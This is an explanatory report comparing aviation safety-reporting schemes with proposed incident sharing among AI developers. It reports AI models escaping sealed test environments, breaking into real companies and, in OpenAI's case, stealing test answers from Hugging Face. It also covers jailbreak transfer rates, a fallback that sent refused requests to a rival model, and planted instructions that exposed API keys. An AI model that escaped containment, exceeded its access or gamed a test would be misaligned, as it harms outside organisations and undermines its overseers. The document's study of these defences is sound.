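Airlines also help decide what the analysts look for. A board of government and industry representatives used to authorise each study. The U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST), which has one chair from industry and one from the FAA, has since developed from that board. A working group first evaluates a possible problem. A second group decides whether to enter it in a national register and study it further, and separate teams for airlines, private aviation and helicopters then develop voluntary fixes.

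Because the FAA takes part in USAST, a journalist or litigant might try to get this material from the agency under the Freedom of Information Act. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports that on 28 October 2026 the FAA finalised an order that generally exempts what others voluntarily submit through USAST from disclosure. The exemption covers risk assessments and meeting records as well as safety reports, and it can last indefinitely. It does not cover information about possible crime, deliberate falsification, recklessness, substance abuse or certain other misconduct. The FAA can still publish de-identified or aggregate findings.

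The proposal for the order, FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025), also excluded information that shows a general "lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". Many honest mistakes would fit that description, so the proposal might not have reassured a cautious airline lawyer much.

### The Denver approach

At Denver's airport, aircraft approaching the parallel runways 16L and 16R side by side could set off TCAS, the cockpit system that warns of a possible collision and tells pilots to climb or descend. ASIAS supplied analysis to a team from the FAA and industry assessing the risk. That work led directly to a new approach to 16R in 2022, angled three degrees to the side, which keeps the two streams of aircraft further apart for longer.

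According to ASIAS, the change ended a decade-long effort, so pooling data did not fix the problem quickly. Its history gives no figure for how much the warnings fell afterwards. The case is still good evidence that the scheme can find a hazard and get a procedure changed before anyone dies. ASIAS says the first airline safety measures based entirely on its data, with no accident or incident to prompt them, came in 2014.

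The larger safety gains are harder to credit to ASIAS because in 2007, the year ASIAS began, the airline safety team reported that the rate of fatal commercial accidents had already fallen by 83%.

### Why the railway version struggled

The Federal Railroad Administration copied the ASRS to create the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for train crews and other railway staff, and NASA runs both. But only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part in the railway scheme, according to Wei and Heim, and some of those withdrew because they thought it was ineffective.

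Getting people to report therefore takes more than a neutral custodian. Wei and Heim attribute the ASRS's success partly to confidentiality and protection from enforcement, and partly to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. Companies left the railway scheme, which suggests that people also need to see something happen after they report. A pilot who complains about a confusing marking and later finds it repainted has a reason to report again. ASIAS had to satisfy companies as well as individuals, so it also needed rules to stop an airline's data from becoming useful to its competitors.

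These conditions probably depend on each other. There would be few reports to act on without protection, and even protected people would have little reason to report if they saw no fixes. Comparing two industries can't show which condition matters most, particularly because the industries differ in many other ways.

### What voluntary reports cannot measure

The ASRS cannot show how often something happens, because people choose whether to report. That choice depends on how frightened they were, whether they expect to get in trouble and how easy the form is. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, and were back to 106,087 by 2023. Those totals do not show whether the risk per flight changed.

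Reporting schemes can capture a very high share of some kinds of events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA receives reports of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. A bird strike often leaves marks on the aircraft, which makes it harder to overlook than a near miss.

The collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport (DCA) shows how poorly safety reports can cover incidents. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, killing 67 people. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) presents the NTSB's comparison of people's reports with radar and other automatic records. The last row of the table comes from an earlier NTSB count that WFDD, a public radio station, reported.

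| Measure of close encounters near DCA | Count |
|---|---|
| Reports of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters | Just over 18 a year |
| TCAS instructions to pilots to avoid another aircraft | 15 a month |
| Aeroplane and helicopter within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |
| Aeroplane and helicopter within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| Aeroplane and helicopter within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |
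| Less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 in just over three years |

The automatic systems recorded more than forty encounters within 1,000 feet for every report filed. Many may have been routine, and "close encounter" had no standard definition. The initial estimates from ASIAS also conflicted with later ones. But the reports had described the right dangers, including crowded airspace, poor communication and helicopters flying above their recommended altitudes.

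The larger failure came after people had reported. The FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse it well enough or act in time, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*. It also failed to act on local controllers' recommendations. Helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had been setting off collision warnings in airliners. The Army took little part in voluntary reporting, and its own safety system had no record of near misses around the airport.

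Protection for people who reported safety problems had also failed. Price includes fear of retaliation for raising safety issues among the problems in the FAA's air traffic organisation. Controllers had a confidential reporting programme of their own, but the FAA was both their regulator and their employer, and a promise about penalties does little to reassure someone who is worried about a manager.

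### What nine industries suggest for AI

Wei and Heim studied nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They looked for design choices that might suit reports of harm from general-purpose AI, but did not try to establish whether such reporting would be worthwhile.

They conclude that one system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, which fits the Frontier Model Forum's case for keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. An investigator who promises never to punish can't hold anyone responsible, so an AI regime meant to serve both purposes may need separate systems. Regulators usually run mandatory reporting systems, but an agency without enforcement powers may be better placed to run a system for learning.

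Wei and Heim see a role for mandatory reports of severe harm, if the law clearly defines what counts. Companies can exploit a vague or badly drawn definition. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then did not report thefts in which attackers had also taken the key. Voluntary channels are better suited to near misses, which are far more common than severe harm. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

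They think it is unclear whether the AI industry should copy the FAA's voluntary schemes. They expect AI developers to be hard to recruit, as railway companies were, and think competition may discourage voluntary reports. Developers have been reluctant to share information about their models and training data, which others may need to learn from a failure. Harm from general-purpose AI can also occur in almost any industry, so the people who know about it are more scattered than pilots and controllers. ASAP depends on labour unions, which hardly exist at AI companies. If an AI regulator tried to reproduce the FAA's close relationship with airlines, it could look like regulatory capture.

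The objection about competition seems the most serious for a sharing scheme among frontier developers. ASIAS shows that rivals will pool sensitive data if a third party holds it and members see only averages. But an average over hundreds of operators hides each one much better than an average over six developers would.

Wei and Heim also limit their study to incidents in which AI harms people or their rights. The study excludes attacks that compromise the AI systems themselves, so it does not settle how developers should report stolen weights. They warn that sharing details of security flaws, and perhaps of misuse, can be dangerous. NASA can publish a pilot's account of a confusing taxiway because it is of little use to an attacker. Anyone could copy working jailbreaks from a public database, so an AI centre could adopt NASA's treatment of reporters without its open database.

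## Does sharing attack reports make competing companies safer?

A company that receives attack reports from others can use them to improve its security, or to keep the same level of security while spending less. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, used a mathematical model that left out competition to show how sharing can lead companies to spend less without becoming safer, and why companies left to themselves may share nothing. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, included competition and found that, under some conditions, fiercer competition makes rivals share more.

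### Cheaper security, but not always better

Gordon and colleagues imagine two companies, each with one set of data to protect, such as customer records. A breach costs a company a fixed amount. Spending on security makes a breach less likely, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If one company shares what it has learned, part of its spending also protects the other.

In one of the paper's examples, two companies would spend 10 and 8 units on security if they shared nothing. If the first shares a quarter of what it knows and the second shares half, the first cuts its spending to about 6.9 units and the second to about 6.3. (The paper prints 6.99 for the first, but its formula gives 6.86.) Half of the second company's 6.3 units also protects the first, which makes the first as secure as if it had spent 10 units itself. Both companies are exactly as secure as before and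 spend less.

That example treats shared knowledge as a perfect substitute for a company's own spending. Without that assumption, sharing can make a company more or less secure. In another example, a company that receives reports cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The company still benefits, because the savings exceed the extra expected loss. In this model, sharing always lowers a company's total expected costs.

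Even the savings depend on someone enforcing the sharing. In the model, when each of the two companies decides for itself how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything. Sending information costs nothing, but the recipient responds by spending less on its own security and so has less to share in return. Gordon and colleagues also expect free riding, in which a member takes other members' reports and contributes none.

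One proposed remedy is for the centre to charge each member for the losses that other members actually suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy in return. A company would then care about other members' breaches as much as its own. But to set the amounts, the centre would have to verify every loss and know how security spending affects each member's risk, and a real centre probably wouldn't know that effect.

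In the model, a company's profits also do not change when its partner has a breach. This leaves out the problem that matters most to AI developers, which is that a company may gain from a rival's breach. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that such a gain alone would give a company a reason to keep quiet.

### When the companies sell competing products

In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, two companies sell similar products. They first choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. Sharing is risky because the information may leak and frighten customers away. Gal-Or and Ghose cite a real example. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws, of passing the company's reports to third parties. The company cut its ties with CERT.

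Sharing also has a benefit that Gordon and colleagues left out. Customers who know that two companies cooperate on security may trust both more, so demand for both products rises. When one company shares, its rival becomes more attractive to customers and can charge more. The first company can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. Companies share most when customers switch easily between the two products, because that is when they gain most from weaker price competition.

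The result fails if sharing reduces demand instead of raising it, in which case the companies share nothing. It also weakens if the shared information lowers a rival's per-unit costs, because the rival can then cut its prices. And it applies only to one kind of competition. The companies share less if customers become more sensitive to price in general, so that both companies sell less at any given price.

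Airlines probably meet the condition about demand better than AI developers do. A passenger who reads about a hacked aircraft may avoid flying altogether. A business that hears about a leak at one AI developer may lose trust in AI, or it may just switch to a competitor, and it is hard to say which would be more common. AI developers also compete on how capable their models are, which the economic model leaves out. A report that helps a rival stop others from copying its best model also helps that rival keep its lead.

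Two other findings from Gal-Or and Ghose are more encouraging for an AI centre. Larger companies share more, and frontier developers are large. A company also shares more when it commits before its rival than when both decide at once, because it expects the rival to follow, and both earn higher profits. But even a centre that maximised its members' combined profits would share less than is best for society, because it would ignore the benefits to customers.

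### A worked example

In both models, the companies decide only once how much to share. Real companies deal with each other for years, which gives them another reason to cooperate.

Suppose a report costs the sender c = 3 in staff time and legal review and gives the recipient a benefit of b = 10. In each round, companies A and B each decide whether to send the other a report.

| | B shares | B keeps quiet |
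|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A gets 7, B gets 7 | A loses 3, B gets 10 |
| **A keeps quiet** | A gets 10, B loses 3 | Both get 0 |

A is better off by 3 if it keeps quiet, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In a single round, neither shares and both get nothing, although each would have got 7 if both had shared.

Now suppose the rounds continue indefinitely, and each company stops sharing for good once the other fails to share. Let d be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with this one, so if d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 today. Sharing in every round is worth 7 + 7d + 7d² + ... = 7/(1 − d). A company that keeps quiet gets 10 now and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good if 7/(1 − d) is at least 10, which means d must be at least 0.3. In general, d must be at least c/b.

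A company that cares about the future will usually meet that threshold. But d also falls if the company doubts there will be a next round, perhaps because it expects to leave the group or to get so far ahead of its rivals that it no longer needs their reports.

Competition adds another cost. If helping a rival costs the sender k in lost advantage, the threshold rises to (c + k)/b.

| Loss from helping a rival (k) | Lowest d at which sharing can last |
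|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 7 or more | None: sharing collapses |

When k is 7, a company loses as much by sending a report as it gains by receiving one, so it gains nothing from cooperating. In a market where every gain to one company is an equal loss to the other, k would be 10 and sharing could never last. But k can also be negative, which is roughly the case in Gal-Or and Ghose's model when sharing raises demand. If a rival's better security brings the sender 4 in extra customer trust, the sender gains 1 from every report and would share even in a single round.

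The thresholds also assume that a company notices after one round that the other has stopped sharing. This is optimistic for attack reports, because a company hiding an attack looks the same as one that had no attacks. If it takes four rounds to notice, the threshold with no competitive loss rises from 0.3 to about 0.74. Anonymous reports make the problem worse, since members cannot see who is contributing. The Aviation ISAC's awards for its top sharers may help.

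A larger group might help AI developers sustain sharing. Writing a report takes the same effort however many companies read it, while the competitive loss grows with every rival that benefits. With six developers and a loss of 2 for each rival helped, each member gives up 13 per round and receives 50, so the threshold is 0.26, compared with 0.5 for two companies with the same loss per rival. But this assumes that all six would stop sharing as soon as one did. More likely, the other five would keep sharing despite the free rider, and then a second company might stop too.

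### Automated Indicator Sharing

The best public figures on who contributes to a sharing scheme come from Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free US government programme that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run since 2016. Participants' computers can send and receive indicators automatically. The 2015 Act, which legally protects companies that share such information, also requires regular audits.

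CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), and the department's inspector general (DHS OIG) carries out the audits. Most of the figures below come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). The number of indicators for 2016 comes from DHS OIG's *DHS Made Limited Progress to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2020).

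| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Total participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | 104 | Nearly 180,000 |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 88 | 1.1 million |
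| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The totals for 2017 and 2018 seem to count some indicators twice, because CISA sent the same ones to both federal and private participants. DHS OIG (2022) also could not verify the totals for 2019 and 2020, because CISA's documents were incomplete and contradicted each other. The exact numbers are therefore not very reliable, though the large swings are real enough.

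Only 2 of the 188 participants shared indicators through the system in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018, so the totals depended on a handful of sources. The collapse in 2022 came after a federal agency that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection.

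This looks like the free riding that Gordon and colleagues predicted, but the audits also point to more ordinary causes. Smaller agencies and companies often lacked the staff and software to put their reports into the required format, even when they could have sent them by email. Some federal agencies did not want their information to reach foreign participants. CISA had nobody working full-time on the programme in 2017 and 2018, and the share of time its manager spent on it fell from 50% to 20%. The figures do not show whether a participant was unable to contribute or chose not to.

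AIS is also a poor test of sharing between rivals. Its participants include government departments, companies from many industries and foreign partners, most of which don't compete with each other. Participants that never sent anything still received the feed, so they had no reason to fear losing it. A small centre whose members pay dues and meet every quarter could do much better.

### Whether the indicators were any use

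For the 2020 audit, DHS OIG asked 17 participants about the quality of the information they received. Eleven said the indicators lacked the background they needed to decide what to do. Five called the programme effective or helpful, and one had no opinion. Six of the 17 had to add information from other sources.

The eight participants interviewed for the next audit had similar complaints. Some had received false positives, which can lead a company that trusts the feed to block a legitimate address. CISA responded by improving a list of known safe indicators so that the system would not send them out.

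Opinions were better in the 2025 audit, in which private participants said that AIS was useful and protected their systems effectively. However, only 10 of the 135 participants DHS OIG asked for their views replied. Companies that like a service are probably more willing to answer questions about it, and the participants did not include companies that had already left.

The number of indicators is also a weak measure of their value. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. At that rate, each indicator cost about $11 in 2023 and a little over $1 in 2024, but nobody has shown that participants were ten times better protected in 2024.

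A broader review, IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), was more positive. It combines the findings of several departments' inspectors general and concludes that sharing improved in 2023 and 2024. But the inspectors mainly checked whether agencies had suitable procedures and passed information promptly to the right people, and did not measure whether the sharing prevented any attacks. Meanwhile, CISA had stopped sharing classified indicators because it decided that they cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that CISA had no firm count of those successes.

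### Overlap and delay in commercial feeds

Companies can also get indicators from public lists or buy them from security firms. Up-to-date information about known threats may help recipients defend themselves against future attacks, an idea that *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) calls "entirely reasonable". These feeds only help if they cover enough threats and arrive in time.

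Bouwman and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, compared the indicators from two paid vendors and found few in common. Indicators that appeared in both feeds reached the second about a month after the first, on average.

The small overlap supports sharing, because if two professional teams see mostly different things, a report from either is likely to contain something new to the other. But the long delays weaken the case, because an attacker can easily change a network address within a month, and the indicator may be useless by then. In the worked example, small overlap raises b and long delays lower it. Paid feeds also differ from an ISAC's reports, because a vendor sells its information and has no reason to hide an embarrassing attack on itself.

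The study also included interviews with 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. Poor coverage bothered them less than the researchers had expected. They cared more about saving their analysts' time than about detecting as many threats as possible, and they mostly judged feeds informally. This makes sense for a busy team, but the fact that a company keeps paying for a feed is therefore weak evidence that the feed prevents attacks.

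### Attacks that did not happen

Survey evidence does not settle the question either. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey that asked companies whom they notified after a security incident. About 48% of those who answered said nobody, and fewer than 10% said an ISAC. Gordon and colleagues took this as a sign that ISAC members shared very little. But the figures they quote do not show how many of the companies belonged to an ISAC, so members may have reported much more often. The survey is also dated, since most of today's centres were young or did not exist in 2002.

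A better survey would still have to account for differences between members and non-members. A company that joins an ISAC usually has a security team and money for dues, so it would probably suffer fewer successful attacks than a small company even if the centre did nothing. But large companies also attract more attackers and are better at noticing intrusions, which can bias the comparison the other way. A simple comparison of breach rates could therefore make an ISAC look more or less effective than it is.

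Prevented attacks are even harder to count. If an airline blocks a domain after a warning and nothing happens, it doesn't know whether the attackers would have used that domain against it. A centre could improve its estimate by recording how many members find a match in their logs after each alert, and whether they find it before or after the attackers get in. It could also send some low-risk alerts to randomly chosen members a day early and compare the results, although the other members might object to the delay.

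*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) credits sharing with the "proactive prevention" of COVID-related fraud, citing a 2022 study of a large sharing community. The pandemic was unusually favourable to sharing because many organisations faced the same new scams at once and had an obvious reason to help one another.

### Raw indicators and explained attacks

Much of the disappointing evidence concerns raw indicators. The complaints about AIS are mostly that indicators came with no explanation of why they were dangerous or whether they were still relevant. The recipients' analysts had to find this out themselves, which uses up the time that buyers of paid feeds were trying to save.

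An analysed report describes how the attackers worked and what stopped them. The public warnings about Scattered Spider's calls to airline help desks are one example. DHS OIG gives another from the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers used a supplier's software to reach its customers. Participants shared malware samples, and CISA and a military cyber unit made them more useful by analysing them and tracing where they came from.

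This suggests that explained attacks are worth more to recipients than bare indicators, though none of these studies compared the two directly. An explanation also takes longer to write and may teach a rival more about the sender. Suppose that a company loses 1 in effort by sending a bare indicator, and the recipient gains 2. By sending a full explanation, it loses 5 (3 in effort and 2 in competitive advantage), and the recipient gains 10. The threshold for lasting cooperation is 0.5 in both cases, so exchanging indicators is no easier to sustain. But each company gains 5 a round from exchanging explanations and only 1 from exchanging indicators. For AI developers, the value of an explanation will depend heavily on whether an attack on one company's model also works on another's.

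## Would one AI developer's attack report help another?

An airline can use another airline's report because the same criminals call both help desks and both companies buy from the same suppliers. AI developers also share attackers and suppliers, but their models differ, and an attack on one model may depend on quirks that no other model has. A report about a network of fraudulent accounts is therefore more likely to help a rival than a report about a jailbreak.

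### How often a jailbreak works on another model

Researchers usually test this by building attacks on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and trying them unchanged on other companies' models. In *JailBound* (2026), attacks built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B succeeded on average 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks succeeded more often on small open models, reaching 41.2% on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The three closed models all date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so current rates could be quite different.

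The gap between companies was wider in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which replayed 40 attacks from one open model on closed models. Claude Opus flatly refused 26 of them and Claude Sonnet 25, while the OpenAI and Google models each flatly refused zero to four. The experiment scored harm from 0 to 5, so some of the answers that weren't flat refusals may have been fairly mild. Still, a report that Google needs urgently could be nearly worthless to Anthropic.

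How well an attack transfers also depends on its type. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, the attack that transferred best succeeded on other models about 43% of the time on average. Several attacks worked more often on the second model than on the one they came from, so a developer that has resisted a jailbreak might still help a rival by sharing it.

Both replay experiments tried attacks developed on open models against closed ones. Members of an AI centre would mostly report attacks on closed models, and those attacks might transfer better. When *ContextualJailbreak* compared open models with each other, attacks developed on stronger models often still worked on smaller ones, but attacks developed on weaker models did not necessarily work on stronger ones. The same may hold among frontier models, but that is a guess.

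Attacks also seem to transfer better between similar models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compared 20 open-weight models in all 380 pairings of source and target, and found no pair of very similar models with weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so a developer can't safely ignore a report just because the sender builds its models differently. If the pattern extends to distilled models, a model trained on Claude's answers may be among the most likely to share Claude's weaknesses, but Anthropic would be least willing to send a report to that model's developer.

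These rates greatly change the earlier example, in which the sender of a report loses 3 and the recipient gains 10. If the recipient gains the 10 only when the jailbreak works on its own model, a transfer rate of 36% cuts the average gain to 3.6 and raises the weight that companies must give to the next round from 0.3 to 0.83. At 30% or below, companies have no incentive to share, even if helping a rival does the sender no competitive harm. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that developers would do better to share the few jailbreaks that are serious or work widely than to share all of them. A recipient can at least find out quickly whether a jailbreak matters by trying it.

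### Users who work across several providers

Some users divide one operation between several companies' models, and each company sees only the part it supplies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April, Claude wrote the messages sent from more than 4,700 fake profiles to at least 25,000 real people. A small model from another provider suggested replies for paid workers, who handled the video calls, and an image-editing model made profile pictures.

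The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed how the business deceived its customers or made money from them. The company whose model edited the portraits presumably had even less evidence. Anthropic gave the relevant details to the other providers. An image company could use such a warning to recognise a fraudster among its customers, which it could hardly do from the pictures alone.

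In another case, in May 2026, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The proposed work would have looked for changes that make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell access. The platform's developers had added a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. They later wrote a test that failed whenever such a request reached Claude.

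The competitor would have seen a scientist's question without the refusal that came before it. Anthropic could see the refusals, and it also saw the fallback because the developers had used Claude to write much of the code. Neither company could have known everything that happened without the other's information. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected labs and with governments, but the operator regained access to Claude within days. A warning can help a rival notice such a user, but it may not keep the user away for long.

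Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical of misuse. They show that some people use more than one provider's models, but not how many people do. OpenAI's investigators have also documented people doing this, including the operators of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who also ran Chinese models on their own machines. A report helps only against the parts of an operation that a recipient can see and shut down.

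### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Distillation fits the ISAC model better, because attackers want similar skills from every leading model and often use the same routes to get them. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has drawn attention to such campaigns since early 2025 and that Google published a tracker of them in 2026. The figures below are Anthropic's own counts of exchanges with Claude, from its February and September announcements.

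| Company | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million between May and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million between May and July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
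| SenseTime | Not named | No count |

The columns don't give a reliable growth rate, because they cover different periods and Anthropic got better at detection. But Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

In February, Anthropic traced the accounts partly through technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronized requests. The timing of MiniMax's campaign matched its public product roadmap. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. After the American companies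 and agencies went further in September, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and it also uses them to argue for export controls on chips. The joint advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI supports much of the story and adds another company, StepFun, which it accuses of copying from both Claude and GPT models. (The advisory has some loose ends of its own. It says DeepSeek copied from a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.)

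A distiller can hide by spreading its accounts across providers. Suppose four providers each investigate a group of accounts only when at least 500 of them look coordinated. A distiller that needs 1,200 accounts can open 300 with each provider without triggering an investigation. If the providers compare records, they can find all 1,200, as long as something connects the accounts, such as a payment card, a network address or the wording of the requests.

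Most of the Chinese labs reach Claude through proxy services called "transfer stations", which resell access through thousands of fake accounts. One network that Anthropic found in February managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Once either developer has identified the shell company and reported it, the other can look for the company's accounts without repeating the investigation.

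The most persuasive case for comparing records involves Zhipu. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public data on software flaws into hacking exercises. It had the best model from one of Anthropic's American rivals solve them, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. The rival might have seen only a customer practising computer security, but Anthropic saw the rival model's answers submitted for grading and could work out that someone was copying that model's skills.

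Zhipu first tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's top generally available model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and the rival's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. So when one developer improves its defences, attackers may move to another, and a warning would be especially useful then.

Sharing would help less against labs that obtain conversations second-hand. SenseTime trained on exchanges with Claude that it had bought from data vendors, who had recorded them from users of other companies' apps and routing services. The users were genuine, so their accounts may not have looked suspicious. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. Those customers thought they were using a Chinese model and asked ordinary, varied questions, which are much harder to recognise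 as an attack than thousands of near-identical prompts. A developer could still warn others about a particular vendor or proxy.

A provider can sometimes detect a campaign without help. Anthropic could see Alibaba's in its own traffic because the campaign was so large. Pooled records are probably most useful for detecting campaigns that are small or just starting, and for identifying who is behind a campaign.

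### Stolen weights and shared suppliers

There is very little public evidence about the theft of frontier model weights. This is only slightly reassuring, because a developer might not notice a theft, and one that did would have good reasons to keep quiet. In the closest case in Anthropic's September account, a Russian-speaking criminal group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model. That access would have let the group use the model but not copy its weights.

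The group had previously broken into hotel-booking and financial platforms. It then attacked a company that sells AI services by planting malicious instructions in an automated system for testing models. The system exposed its API keys (credentials that let software use a model), including keys from several AI providers. The group attacked roughly thirty AI companies from the same infrastructure in about four days. It found one method that worked and repeated it with small changes. It tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model, and all failed.

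Existing ISACs handle this sort of attack well. The method did not depend on how any company's model worked, so a company hit on the first day could have warned later targets without revealing anything about its own model. But the warning would have had to go out within hours and reach small suppliers, which hold larger companies' keys and may not belong to a centre for frontier developers.

Other criminals targeted LiteLLM, a shared tool for connecting programs to many providers' models. Anthropic saw several of them attack companies that use LiteLLM and resell or repackage AI models. If one company finds a weakness in such a tool, the finding matters to every other user, just as a flaw one airline finds in a common check-in system matters to the other airlines that use it.

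Attackers who target staff could also try the same approach on several developers. Suppose a fake recruiter offers an engineer a job and sends a coding test that contains malware. The recruiter may well have written to engineers at other companies too, since few people know how to train frontier models and rival developers compete to hire them. The engineer's company could share the recruiter's name, the email domain and the hash of the malicious file without revealing what the engineer was working on. Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters, whom Anthropic also describes, already use phone calls and phishing to trick employees into giving them access.

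### When models broke into real companies during tests

In the summer of 2026, four developers disclosed that their own models had entered real companies' systems during security tests. These incidents are the best natural test so far of whether one developer acts on another's report, although they were not attacks by outsiders. The test depends on the dates, which come from the companies' own statements and several press accounts.

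| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April and May | Earliest incidents involving Claude, and three involving Google's Gemini, with no public disclosure |
| 11 July | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who did it |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models did it |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts checking its own test records |
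| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular, a contractor that had run the tests |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI of a separate incident |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses the Irregular incident and others from British government tests |
| 5 August | Meta confirms an incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three |

OpenAI (2026) was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and used it to escape a closed test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut them out after two days and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

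For five days after Hugging Face announced the attack, the public did not know which model was behind it. Willison, who blogs about AI, quotes Hugging Face's statement that the model was "still not known". OpenAI says that its own security team discovered the unusual activity but does not say when, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face's statement came first and led OpenAI to check its logs.

Anthropic's case is much clearer. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. It searched 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It found suspicious records on the first day, stopped its cyber tests, and had identified all three incidents by the next. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed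 anything. (Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.)

Anthropic checked its own records because of OpenAI's report and found real intrusions that might otherwise have stayed hidden. In one incident, Claude attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI's models had exploited a new flaw, while Claude went through an internet connection that should not have been open. A report can therefore be useful even if the recipient does not have the same fault, because it can give the recipient an idea of what to look for. The report also led to changes at Anthropic. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* credits the OpenAI disclosure with showing that the company needed to harden the test environments themselves.

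Anthropic's review is good evidence that reports help competitors. However, OpenAI's report was public, so the review is not good evidence that a private centre would have been quicker or better. A centre might have helped earlier if someone had noticed the incidents in April and May and told the other companies that used Irregular, but apparently nobody did. Anthropic did not know about its own cases until July.

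The later disclosures are weaker evidence of developers learning from each other. Two days after Anthropic contacted Irregular, the contractor told OpenAI about its separate incident and mentioned related ones at other labs, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic's message may have prompted that wider check, but no company has publicly confirmed this. Meta confirmed its case after The Information reported it (Fortune, 2026). Google confirmed its three cases after the Wall Street Journal approached it.

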